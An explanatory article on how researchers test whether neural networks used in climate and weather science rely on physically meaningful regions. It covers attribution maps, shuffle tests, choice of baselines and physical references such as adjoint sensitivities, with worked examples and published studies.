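# Checking whether a model uses physically meaningful regions, and testing its reliance on spatial structure by shuffling the input

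## What the two checks ask

Many sciences now use neural networks, which are models that learn a rule from examples, to make predictions from maps and images, such as rainfall from ocean temperatures, disease from a scan, or a manufacturing fault from a picture of a silicon wafer. Researchers usually judge such a model by its accuracy on examples held back from training. Accuracy doesn't show how the model reaches its answers, and a rule that works for a bad reason can stop working when conditions change. Researchers often use two checks to investigate how a model makes its predictions. One compares the parts of the input that influenced the model's predictions with the parts that experts know to matter. The other shuffles the positions of the input values and measures how much accuracy falls.

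In a constructed example, a forecaster trains a network on past years to predict each autumn whether the coming winter will be wetter or drier than average in one coastal region. Each input is a map of 1,000 ocean cells. Each cell holds a sea-surface temperature anomaly, the difference between that autumn's temperature and the long-term average at that spot. The output is a single number, positive for wet and negative for dry. The real driver of rainfall in this region is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, and the network is right in 75% of the held-out years. The question is whether the network uses El Niño to make its predictions.

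### Relevance maps

An attribution method scores each part of an input for its influence on, or contribution to, a model's output. A relevance map is those scores laid out in the shape of the input. For the rainfall network, it has one score per ocean cell for one particular autumn, which the forecaster can plot in colour on a world map. Methods use different formulas, so their scores mean different things. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which has the longest record in climate work, passes the network's output backwards layer by layer, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed, until every input cell has a share.

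The forecaster then needs a physical reference to compare the map with, which is a region, pattern or sensitivity field that comes from a source other than the model. For El Niño, the obvious candidate is the Niño3.4 region, which climatologists use to track it. This is the rectangle of ocean between 5°S and 5°N and between 170°W and 120°W. High scores inside the rectangle give the forecaster some reason to think the network has picked up the right signal.

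Relevance maps of this kind entered the geosciences around 2020. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) knew of no earlier published use of layer-wise relevance propagation in the field when they wrote *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*. They trained very small networks, with two hidden layers of eight units each, on maps of sea-surface temperature. One network classified months as El Niño or its cold counterpart, La Niña, and got all 168 test months right. The relevance was mostly in the tropical Pacific and shifted between its central and eastern parts with the type of event. The region the network should rely on was known in advance, because the labels came from the average temperature of the Niño3.4 region.

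Their other network resembles the one in the rainfall example. It predicted, about 60 days ahead, whether temperatures at a point near the west coast of North America would be above or below normal, and it was right 67% of the time. Relevance was concentrated in the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific, which earlier studies had identified as sources of predictability for that coast. No region defined the labels this time, so the evidence for the map was its agreement with those studies and a comparison with linear regression.

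Toms and colleagues published the work in the *Journal of Advances in Modeling Earth Systems* in 2020. That same year, Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn's *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* presented the method to meteorologists who work with satellite images. It has since become common practice. *CNN-based forecasting of early winter NAO using sea surface temperature* (2026) uses attribution to identify the ocean regions behind forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure over that ocean, and *GeoXplain* (2026) is a toolkit for drawing attribution maps for large AI weather models. Ways of judging the maps have developed more slowly. Higgs, Jones and colleagues reviewed the field in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) and found that it still relies largely on expert judgement to tell physical signals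 from by-products of the method.

### Shuffles

A shuffle rearranges the values within an input, changing where or when they occur but not the values themselves. To shuffle one autumn's map, the forecaster randomly reassigns its 1,000 anomalies to the 1,000 cells. The shuffled map has the same average and the same warmest value, but no tongue of warm water along the equator. If accuracy drops from 75% to about 50%, which is chance level, the network depended on where the warmth was, and if accuracy stays at 75%, it did not.

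*Position* (2025) reports that, in one configuration, a network classifying handwritten digits had a test error of 2.2% when trained and tested on intact images, and 46% when trained and tested on images that were each given their own random shuffle. Guessing among ten digits would give an error of about 90%, so the shuffled images still held some useful information. This was presumably the amount of ink, since a 1 needs less than an 8 and shuffling doesn't change the amount. When every image had the same shuffle, the error was only 6%, so the kind of shuffle matters a great deal.

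A shuffling test can also vary how much of the input is shuffled. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes a model that classifies tissue slides from many small patches. The experiment permuted the recorded coordinates of a growing fraction of patches, leaving the content of every patch unchanged. Performance fell further as more coordinates were permuted. This graded drop is better evidence of reliance on spatial structure than a single before-and-after comparison.

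### Why one check needs the other

Suppose the rainfall network averages all 1,000 anomalies and predicts a wet winter whenever the ocean as a whole is warm, without having learned the El Niño pattern. The forecaster applies a common attribution method that multiplies each cell's value by the network's sensitivity to that cell. The sensitivity is 1/1,000 everywhere, so the score is proportional to the anomaly. In an El Niño autumn, a cell in the equatorial Pacific at +2°C scores 0.002, and a cell in the mid-Atlantic at +0.1°C scores 0.0001. The relevance map therefore highlights the Niño3.4 region, which satisfies the forecaster.

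That map is correct, since those cells did contribute most to the average that year. But the network would have given the same output if the warm water had been off the coast of Norway, and the map doesn't show this. A shuffle does, because rearranging 1,000 numbers leaves their average unchanged, so the network's output and accuracy stay exactly the same.

The shuffle test also has a limitation, which is that it doesn't show which locations a network relies on. A network that relied on a patch of the Indian Ocean, where temperatures happened to track the rainfall for a few decades, could lose just as much accuracy under a shuffle as one that used the Pacific. A relevance map could show which region each network used.

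In *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers*, Radke, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to networks that detect cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in simulated weather. Relevance fell on physically sensible features, such as peaks of humidity and circular winds for cyclones. Yet similar humidity values counted for a cyclone in some places and against one in others, which suggests that the networks also used the shape of the pattern. The method scores individual grid points and cannot assign relevance to a shape, so the role of shape remained a well-supported hypothesis. A shuffle that breaks up the shapes and keeps the values would test it more directly.

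### The other permutation test

Researchers use the name "permutation test" for a second procedure, more precisely called permutation importance. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (2024) traces it to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. It moves values between examples but keeps their positions within each example. Suppose the rainfall network also takes a map of soil moisture. To find out how much the network depends on the ocean, the forecaster shuffles the ocean maps between years, giving 1998 the map from 1985, 1985 the map from 2007, and so on. The forecaster leaves the soil maps in place and records the drop in accuracy. Each ocean map stays intact, including El Niño, but is paired with the wrong year.

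The drop measures the variable's importance but gives no information about spatial arrangement. For example, swapping maps between years would greatly worsen the ocean-averaging network's performance, because each year would get another year's average, even though shuffling cells within a map would have no effect.

Lagerquist (2020), in *Significance-tested and physically constrained interpretation of a deep-learning model for tornadoes*, uses "the permutation test" in this between-examples sense. The network predicted tornadoes within the next hour from radar images and a profile of the air near the storm, and the test ranked radar reflectivity and vorticity (rotation) as the most important variables. Lagerquist cautions that if accuracy stays high after one variable is shuffled, that variable may be unimportant or may be so strongly correlated with others that the network can do without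 it.

Two variants make the distinction less clear. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) divides each picture into 196 square patches and swaps one patch position at a time between pictures. This gives each patch a score, so permutation importance here works as an attribution method and produces a relevance map. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II* (2022) first shuffles the pixels within each image of a variable and then shuffles the order of the images. This suits the tutorial's purpose of ranking satellite and radar variables, but the loss it measures mixes both effects, so it cannot be used to decide whether arrangement mattered.

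### Four questions

If the rainfall network does well on both checks, a reader might draw four separate conclusions: the map correctly describes the network, the map looks right to a climatologist, the network predicts well in years like those it learned from, and it will also predict well somewhere new. Any of these can be true without the others.

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what experts expect to see. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. For example, a judge might see a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. They also argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would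 already understand the model and would not need the explanation. On this view, comparing a relevance map with the Niño3.4 region tests plausibility, however carefully the forecaster does it.

*ConwayNet* (2026) measured how a sensitivity map can be a poor guide to what a network relies on. The networks in that study classify images of digits and include lateral inhibition, a mechanism by which neighbouring units damp one another. Their maps show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and the sensitivity concentrates on the digit. For one network, the map agrees with the effect of noise, since it places 1% of the sensitivity on the more distant background and noise there does no harm. Another network's map also favours the digit, yet noise on the background cut its accuracy to 79.8%, compared with 85.3% when noise fell on an equal number of pixels in the digit. Its map reflected a sensitivity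 built into the inhibition mechanism.

Some misleading features of a map come from the attribution method. An artefact is structure in a relevance map, or in the data, that comes from the method, the instrument or the data collection rather than the phenomenon. Radke and colleagues found a simple artefact after rescaling every variable so that its average was zero. Their version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives zero relevance to any input of zero, whether or not the network uses it. When they added 10 to all the rescaled values and retrained, detection scores hardly changed, but relevance appeared for near-average humidity, where there had been a gap. The rainfall forecaster would have the same problem. Water at its normal temperature in the equatorial Pacific is good evidence that no El Niño is under way, but it would get no relevance on the map.

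*Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) tests separately whether its attributions are faithful to the model, whether they agree with a physical simulator, and whether they come from training or from the network's architecture alone. For the last test, it ran the same attribution on untrained copies of the network. The attribution to rain in these copies was at most 0.15 cm of the forecast at the 90th percentile, so the trained network's attribution to rain came from training.

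Good prediction on familiar data can mislead because a model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but is not part of the phenomenon the model is meant to capture. In the rainfall example, suppose the ocean warmed over the training decades and winters in the region happened to grow wetter over the same period. The averaging network could then use the ocean's average temperature to estimate the year and predict wetter winters for later years, which would explain how it reached 75%. Held-out years from the same decades share the coincidence, so the test score would not reveal the shortcut. Toms and colleagues removed the linear trend from every grid point before training, which eliminates this particular shortcut.

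*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the category, because it had learned the corners and ignored the shapes. (Similarly, a network for detecting pneumonia in chest radiographs relied on recognising the hospital.) The star-and-moon network could easily have passed both checks. Its relevance might well have fallen on the star itself, and shuffling the pixels would have ruined its accuracy because it relied entirely on location.

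The remaining case is an unfamiliar problem, meaning a region, event, instrument, population or physical regime that is in neither the training data nor the ordinary test data. For the rainfall network, this could be an ocean 1.5°C warmer than any in the record. The averaging network would then predict a wet winter every year. A network that had learned the El Niño pattern would probably do better, unless the link between El Niño and the region's rainfall had also changed with the climate.

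## Choosing an attribution method and a physical reference to match it

To check the rainfall network's relevance map against physics, a forecaster has to choose an attribution method and a physical reference that measure the same kind of quantity. Some attribution methods measure how much the output would respond if a cell changed, while others divide the output among the cells, and the two can rank the same cells differently. Physical references differ in the same way. If the forecaster compares one kind of quantity with the other, a network that has learned the physics perfectly can appear wrong.

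### What the main methods compute

All of these methods explain a single number, written $f(x)$, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the list of input values. The rainfall network already produces one number, but if a weather model produces whole maps, the researcher first picks a single number to summarize them, such as the average wind energy over one bay.

The simplest score is the gradient, which many papers call saliency:

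$$S_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when input $i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. It describes only small changes around one particular set of input values, so it can be misleading. Suppose the rainfall network's output stops rising once the equatorial Pacific is 1.5°C warmer than normal. In an autumn when the Pacific is 2°C warmer than normal, the gradient there is zero, even though the warm water produced the wet forecast.

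Input times gradient is the method that produced the ocean-averaging network's misleading map:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model with no constant term, this is exactly the amount that input $i$ adds to the output. In other models it is an approximation, and the scores add up only roughly to $f(x) - f(0)$, the difference between the actual output and the output for an input of all zeros.

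In layer-wise relevance propagation, if unit $j$ has activation $a_j$ and connects to unit $k$ in the next layer with weight $w_{jk}$, its relevance is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}} \, R_k$$

Each unit therefore passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays about the same from layer to layer. This rule has several common variants. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator so that a sum near zero doesn't inflate the scores. The gamma rule gives positive contributions extra weight, and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule drops negative contributions.

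For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, the basic rule gives much the same result as input times gradient. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which discards the evidence against an answer, can give a very different result. That may be acceptable when the aim is to see what supported a class label, but temperature and rainfall usually reflect a balance of opposing influences. Higgs and colleagues advise against the rule for outputs that can be positive or negative, but they consider it a natural choice for one network that estimated radar reflectivity, because that output is never negative and the researchers cared mostly about extremes.

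Integrated gradients needs a baseline $x'$, an input that the researcher chooses for comparison:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far input $i$ has moved. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the example where the output levels off at 1.5°C, the gradient is positive for the first three-quarters of the path from 0 to 2°C, so the Pacific gets credit for the wet forecast.

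Shapley values also add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Every input starts at its baseline value, and the inputs then switch to their actual values one at a time. The score for input $i$ is the change in the output when $i$ switches, averaged over every possible order:

$$A_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

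Here $N$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is the set that has already switched, and $f(S)$ is the output at that point. A map of 1,000 cells has $2^{1000}$ such sets, so software such as SHAP approximates the sum.

These methods can disagree when inputs interact. For example, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, $f = a^2 b$ has an output of 1 to divide between $a$ and $b$. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to $a$ and 1/3 to $b$. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because neither produces any output without the other. Input times gradient gives 2 to $a$ and 1 to $b$, which add up to three times the output.

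Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, works on a late layer of a convolutional network instead of on the input. Such a layer holds a stack of feature maps $F^k$, small grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, adds the maps together, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial F^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k F^k_{uv}\Big)$$

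where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The result is coarse. If the layer has a 7 × 7 grid and the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 pixels. Grad-CAM scores are not a response per degree, and they don't add up to the output, so the only sensible comparison is with a region. They can help to answer whether a network looked at the tumour, but not whether it responds to humidity as strongly as the atmosphere does.

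### When gradient and contribution disagree

Suppose the rainfall network has just two inputs, the temperature anomalies of the equatorial Pacific ($p$) and of a patch of the Atlantic ($a$), and its output is $2p + 5a$. This autumn the Pacific anomaly is +2.0°C and the Atlantic anomaly is +0.1°C, so the output is 4.5.

Gradients and contributions rank the two oceans differently, and both rankings are correct. The gradients are 2 for the Pacific and 5 for the Atlantic, so one degree of extra warmth would affect the forecast more in the Atlantic. The contributions are 2 × 2.0 = 4.0 for the Pacific and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the Atlantic, so this year's wet forecast comes mostly from the Pacific.

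Those contributions assume a baseline of zero, meaning an ocean at its normal temperature. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) points out that the full expression for a linear model is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is the baseline value, and that this reduces to the familiar $w_i x_i$ only when the baseline is zero. If the forecaster wants to know why the forecast is wetter than last year's, the natural baseline is last autumn. Suppose the Pacific was at +1.9°C and the Atlantic at −0.4°C that autumn, for an output of 1.8. The difference to explain is 2.7, of which the Pacific contributes 0.2 and the Atlantic 2.5. The Atlantic now ranks first, although the network, the autumn being explained and the method are unchanged.

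Mamalakis and colleagues showed the same effect in a full-sized climate problem, using 80 simulations from one climate model, each running from 1850 to 2100. Their network took a map of one year's surface temperatures from a single simulation and estimated the global mean temperature across all 80, an average that removes most of the natural variation. Its average error was about 0.07°C. They then explained the network's output for one simulated map of 2022, which was 15.4°C, against four baselines.

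| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Mid-latitude land and ocean, including the Himalayas and the Southern Ocean |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
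| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Much of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia and North America |

The Himalayas are among the most important regions for explaining why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but they hardly stand out against a baseline of zero. A climatologist who expected to see them would therefore judge the network differently depending on which map they looked at. With the 2025 baseline, that year's strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific received little relevance, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore natural variation.

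A zero baseline made little physical sense here, since it represents a planet at 0°C everywhere. If the inputs are standardised anomalies, zero means average conditions, which is often a reasonable choice. Layer-wise relevance propagation and input times gradient normally fix the baseline at zero, so researchers who use them set the baseline when they rescale the data, perhaps without noticing. Radke and colleagues changed their relevance maps of humidity by adding 10 to every input value.

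The baseline also matters when researchers check whether several methods agree. In this experiment, integrated gradients and a Shapley approximation gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline. If they had used different baselines, the maps would have differed, and a reader could easily have thought the methods were the cause.

### Physical references, from strongest to weakest

The strongest reference is a sensitivity derived from the system's governing equations. Differentiating them gives the true response to a small change in each input, without relying on anyone's opinion about which regions matter. The equations must be fully known, which in practice limits this method to small or idealised systems.

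For the real atmosphere, the nearest equivalent is an adjoint sensitivity from a numerical weather model. The older way to test a weather model's sensitivity is to make one change to the starting conditions, rerun the forecast and compare the results. Errico (1997) explains in *What Is an Adjoint Model?* that this reveals the effect of that change only, and that a different change of similar size and location might have a very different effect. An adjoint model applies the chain rule backwards through the forecast, from a chosen quantity such as a storm's central pressure to the starting conditions. One backward pass gives that quantity's gradient with respect to every starting value. Neural networks compute their gradients in the same way, so an adjoint sensitivity and a gradient map are the same kind of quantity.

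When a network and an adjoint disagree, either could be wrong. An adjoint sensitivity describes the numerical model, which only approximates the atmosphere, and it is accurate only for changes small enough that the response stays nearly proportional to them. Errico notes that most adjoints of the time also simplified some of the physics, for instance by leaving out certain heating terms.

An independently annotated region is an even weaker reference, because it gives a location but no size or sign. One example is a tumour outline drawn by a radiologist who hasn't seen the model's map. Researchers can measure how much the map and the outline overlap, but the relevant information may lie outside the object. Tomorrow's storm depends on today's air upwind, so a correct sensitivity map could fall entirely outside an outline of the storm.

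Patterns from the literature, such as the Niño3.4 region or a published link between two oceans, leave more room for choice. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, used this kind of reference for a network that forecasts El Niño up to 20 months ahead. They averaged its gradients over 11 El Niño events and kept only the statistically significant cells. From about nine months before the peak, warmth in the eastern tropical Pacific raised the forecast, which fits a well-known feedback: warm water weakens the trade winds, causing more warming. Cool water in the tropical North Atlantic also raised it, as did cool water in the eastern Indian Ocean later on. Chen and colleagues found a published mechanism for each. They call this consistency with established dynamics rather than direct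 validation, which seems right, because the literature on El Niño is so large that they could have found mechanisms for many other patterns too.

The same study checked that the gradients did not come from just one or two extreme events, and that they predicted how the forecast changed when the inputs moved by realistic amounts. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, ran a related check on their own neural weather model. They replaced parts of its forecast with the observed weather as it ran. Correcting the tropics made almost no difference to mid-latitude forecasts, which agreed with a gradient map that showed almost no influence from the tropics. These checks compare the map with the network's own behaviour, so they support the map's faithfulness but don't provide a physical reference.

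An expert's judgement after seeing the map is the weakest reference of all, and also the commonest.

### Why the reference has to come first

*GeoXplain*, which presents a toolkit for drawing attribution maps, includes a usage scenario that shows how scientists tend to look for a physical explanation after seeing a map. A scientist asks why a weather model forecast a certain humidity over Zurich. The map highlights a patch southeast of the city and another near Lyon. The scientist overlays the humidity field, then the temperature field, and notices that the highlighted areas are slightly warm. A map for a later forecast step highlights western France and northern Spain instead. The scientist adds the winds, which blow from there towards Zurich, and the pattern then looks meteorologically plausible. The paper warns that such visual agreement is not enough to establish a mechanism.

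This is a fine way to come up with a hypothesis, but it's a poor test of one, because every overlay is another chance to find a match by coincidence. If a meaningless map has a one-in-five chance of appearing to match any given field, and the scientist tries ten unrelated fields, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real weather fields are related to one another, so the actual figure would differ, but trying more fields would still make a coincidental match more likely.

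The forecaster should therefore write down the comparison before computing any map: the output to explain, the attribution method and its baseline, the reference, the sign expected from the physics, and the score that will count as agreement. If the forecaster then finds a better reference by looking at the map, they can test it on years that were not used to find it.

The reference must also be the same kind of quantity as the map. In the two-input example, suppose the true physics is exactly $2p + 5a$, so the network is perfect. A sensitivity derived from the equations ranks the Atlantic first, but an input-times-gradient map ranks the Pacific first, so the network fails the comparison despite being correct. For a fair comparison, the forecaster can either compare the network's gradients with the physical ones or multiply the physical gradients by the same anomalies and compare contributions.

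### A test with known equations: Lorenz-63

Higgs and colleagues measured how much this matching matters. They used Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of convection, known as Lorenz-63, which has three variables and three equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

with $\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$ and $\beta = 8/3$. Over time, the three values trace out a butterfly shape with two lobes. Within a lobe, states that start close together stay close for a while. In the corridor between the lobes, a tiny difference in $x$ or $y$ can decide which lobe the system enters next.

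They trained a network as an emulator, a fast substitute for the equations. It took the three values at one moment and predicted them 0.25 time units later. It had three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units, and its normalised error on test data was 0.67%.

They then derived a reference for each family of methods from the equations alone. For the gradient, the reference was the matrix of true derivatives of the three later values with respect to the three earlier ones. For input times gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, they multiplied each true derivative by the current value of its input. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, they averaged the true derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplied the average by the input's distance from the baseline. Only the matrix of derivatives is a standard tool in meteorology, and they believe the other two references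 are new.

At 500 states on the butterfly, they compared seven methods (counting the three propagation rules separately) with all three references, using four metrics:

- Sign agreement is the share of scores with the same sign as the reference. It leaves out the smallest quarter of the reference values, whose signs are mostly numerical noise.
- Dominant-variable accuracy is how often the method and the reference pick the same input as the most influential. Guessing would be right one time in three.
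- Mean rank correlation measures whether they put all three inputs in the same order.
- Magnitude correlation measures whether the method's scores are large where the reference values are large, across all states, inputs and outputs.

Each family agreed best with its own reference. The magnitude correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 for matched pairs, excluding the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, and 0.19 to 0.33 for mismatched pairs. The network was the same in every comparison, but a researcher who picked a mismatched pair could have concluded that it had learned very little of the physics.

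Sign agreement exposed mismatches much less clearly. It was 0.90 to 1.00 for matched pairs and 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. Discarding the signs is no better. When Higgs and colleagues compared the methods with one another, gradients and the input-times-gradient family were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02), but the absolute values of the same scores had correlations of up to 0.35. Many published maps show only absolute values, which makes different quantities look more alike than they are.

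The alpha-1-beta-0 rule differed even from the other two propagation rules. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with input times gradient, compared with 0.95 for theirs.

The choice of baseline affected the scores here as well. With the average state as the baseline, integrated gradients scored the two lobes about equally. When the researchers moved the baseline to the far edge of the left lobe, the scores fell almost to zero near the baseline and became large on the right lobe. They also computed Shapley values, using real states close to the one being explained as the baseline. These scores closely resembled gradients, as expected, because both then describe small departures from the current state.

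### Good forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

Higgs and colleagues also looked at where on the butterfly the network matched the physics. For each state, they measured how unevenly the true system stretches small differences by dividing the greatest stretching by the least. This ratio is high in the unstable corridor. For six of the seven methods, disagreement with the matching reference fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. Forecast error rose weakly with the ratio (0.23). The network's sensitivities were therefore often least accurate in the stable lobes, where its forecasts were best.

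An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true relationship in a stable region is $y = 0.1x$, and a network has learned $y = 0.1x + 0.001\sin(200x)$. Its predictions are never off by more than 0.001, but its slope varies between −0.1 and 0.3, so it sometimes has the wrong sign. With the same ripple in an unstable region where the true relationship is $y = 10x$, the slope stays between 9.8 and 10.2, an error of at most 2%. Training penalises errors in the prediction and not in the slope, so nothing removes the ripple in either region. The ripple ruins the sensitivity only where the true response is weak, which is why many different sets of sensitivities will produce good forecasts in a stable region.

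The study's measure of disagreement probably adds to the effect. The cosine between the two sets of scores depends mostly on the largest values. Where the system strongly amplifies differences in one direction, a network that gets this direction right will score well even if its other sensitivities are poor. The result is still a good reason to report agreement separately for stable and unstable conditions, and it rules out using forecast accuracy as a stand-in for physical realism.

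Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in a larger system, a simulated layer of fluid heated from below. They trained four network designs on the same 50 simulations and derived the adjoint from the code that produced those simulations, so differences between physical models could not explain any disagreement. All four networks forecast well, with average relative errors below about 0.12 over 100 steps. They compared each network's gradients with the adjoint sensitivities for the temperature of a small target region 20 steps ahead. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, was about 0.8 for the best network, 0.5 for the next, and 0.3 for the other two.

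One of the two networks at 0.3 was the second most accurate forecaster of the four. On a different measure, error relative to the size of the true sensitivities, three of the networks averaged between 1.4 and about 2, which is worse than the 1 that a map of all zeros would score. Yet the gradients correctly predicted how each network responded when the researchers changed its starting conditions, so the maps were faithful to the networks and the errors came from what the networks had learned.

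### Cyclone Xynthia

Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, made the comparison for a real storm, Cyclone Xynthia, which formed near the Azores in February 2010 and killed more than 50 people in western Europe. A 2014 study had already used the adjoint of COAMPS, a conventional weather model, to find which atmospheric features on 26 February most affected the storm's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later.

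The new study repeated the calculation with the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO), an AI model that forecasts six hours at a time. The researchers ran it for six steps, averaged the predicted kinetic energy over the same bay, and computed the gradient of that average with respect to the starting conditions.

The two sets of maps looked very similar. Both highlighted a narrow band of moisture within an atmospheric river, stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal, with negative values on either side, so a sharper contrast between moist and dry air would have strengthened the storm. Both also had an S-shaped pattern in the north–south wind off Portugal. The AI model's patterns were coarser and their peaks lower. When the researchers changed the starting conditions along the AI model's gradients, by amounts typical of measurement uncertainty, the kinetic energy rose or fell by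 up to 70 m²/s² in a storm where it exceeded 200 m²/s². When they moved the same changes 20° west, the forecast barely responded.

The 2014 study is a good physical reference because it predates the AI maps, specifies the target and lead time, and supplies gradients that can be compared with the AI model's gradients. The comparison is weaker, and Baño-Medina and colleagues call it "purely qualitative". The two models started from different data, had different variables and resolutions, and defined kinetic energy slightly differently, so the researchers judged the similarity by eye and didn't score it.

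The maps also differed in important ways. The AI model was sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere that have no known physical link to low-level winds a day and a half later. It was by far most sensitive to geopotential, which is roughly the height at which the air reaches a given pressure. COAMPS calculates geopotential from its other variables and has no separate sensitivity to it, so the close match covers only moisture, temperature and wind. For geopotential, the researchers could say only that the wave-like pattern of sensitivity looked like those in earlier adjoint studies and that it moved upstream at longer lead times, as it should.

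Xynthia was also in the AI model's training data, where it made up only 0.01% of the samples. The researchers reasonably argue that this is too little for the model to have fitted this storm in particular, but Xynthia still doesn't test the model on an unfamiliar event. The resemblance shows considerably more than SFNO's accurate forecast could, but it supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that in this storm SFNO responded to moisture, temperature and wind in much the same places as a physics-based model did.

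Other AI weather models have matched an adjoint less closely. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, tested GraphCast, which is entirely a neural network, and NeuralGCM, which combines conventional equations for the airflow with neural networks for smaller-scale processes. They first confirmed that they had computed GraphCast's gradients correctly, with one check agreeing to 15 digits. They then examined how the temperature at a point in the jet stream depended on conditions six hours earlier. In the adjoint of MPAS-A, a conventional model, it depended on conditions upstream, as it should in a strong wind. GraphCast's sensitivity to temperature was confined to the point itself. Its sensitivity to wind extended upstream, but its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times that of MPAS-A. NeuralGCM had sensible upstream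 patterns with noise at various heights.

Some of the disagreement over humidity may come from the reference, because the MPAS-A adjoint omits convection and other processes too small for its grid, while the networks' gradients include their effects. This explanation fits the temperature result less well, because the missing upstream influence comes from large-scale waves that the adjoint represents.

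## Testing the explanation tool where the right answer is known

Suppose the rainfall network's relevance map shows almost no relevance in the Niño3.4 region. The network may not have used El Niño, or it may have used it and the attribution method failed to show it. A map that highlights the region is just as ambiguous, because some methods highlight any large patch of unusually warm or cold water, whether or not the network uses it. A forecaster can't tell from the map alone whether the network or the attribution method is at fault.

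The forecaster can avoid this problem by first testing the method on a task with a known answer. Researchers build a task in which they control which inputs matter, train a network until it has learned the task almost perfectly, and check whether the method identifies those inputs. The Lorenz-63 comparison by Higgs and colleagues was such a test, with only three inputs. Other researchers have run these tests on whole maps, photographs and brain scans.

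### A synthetic ocean

In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) built the first benchmark of this kind for geoscience. They first generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies, each with 458 ocean cells. They drew the maps from a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with correlations taken from monthly observations. The maps therefore have warm and cold patches of realistic size, and distant regions that tend to warm together in reality also do so in the maps.

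Next they needed a target whose causes they knew exactly. They gave each cell its own function and added up the results:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

A function of this form is called additively separable. Each $C_i$ is a line with five bends that passes through zero, and neighbouring cells have similar lines. The cells don't interact, so with a baseline of zero, the true contribution of cell $i$ is $C_i(x_i)$. For example, if a Pacific cell adds 0.4 per degree of warming up to 1.5°C and nothing more beyond that, its true contribution at +2°C is 0.6. The function $a^2b$ from the previous section wouldn't work as a target because there is no single correct way to divide its output between $a$ and $b$.

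They then trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the target, compared with 65% for a linear regression. This accuracy matters because the known contributions are those of $F$, not the network. A bad attribution map can be blamed on the attribution method only if the network nearly matches $F$.

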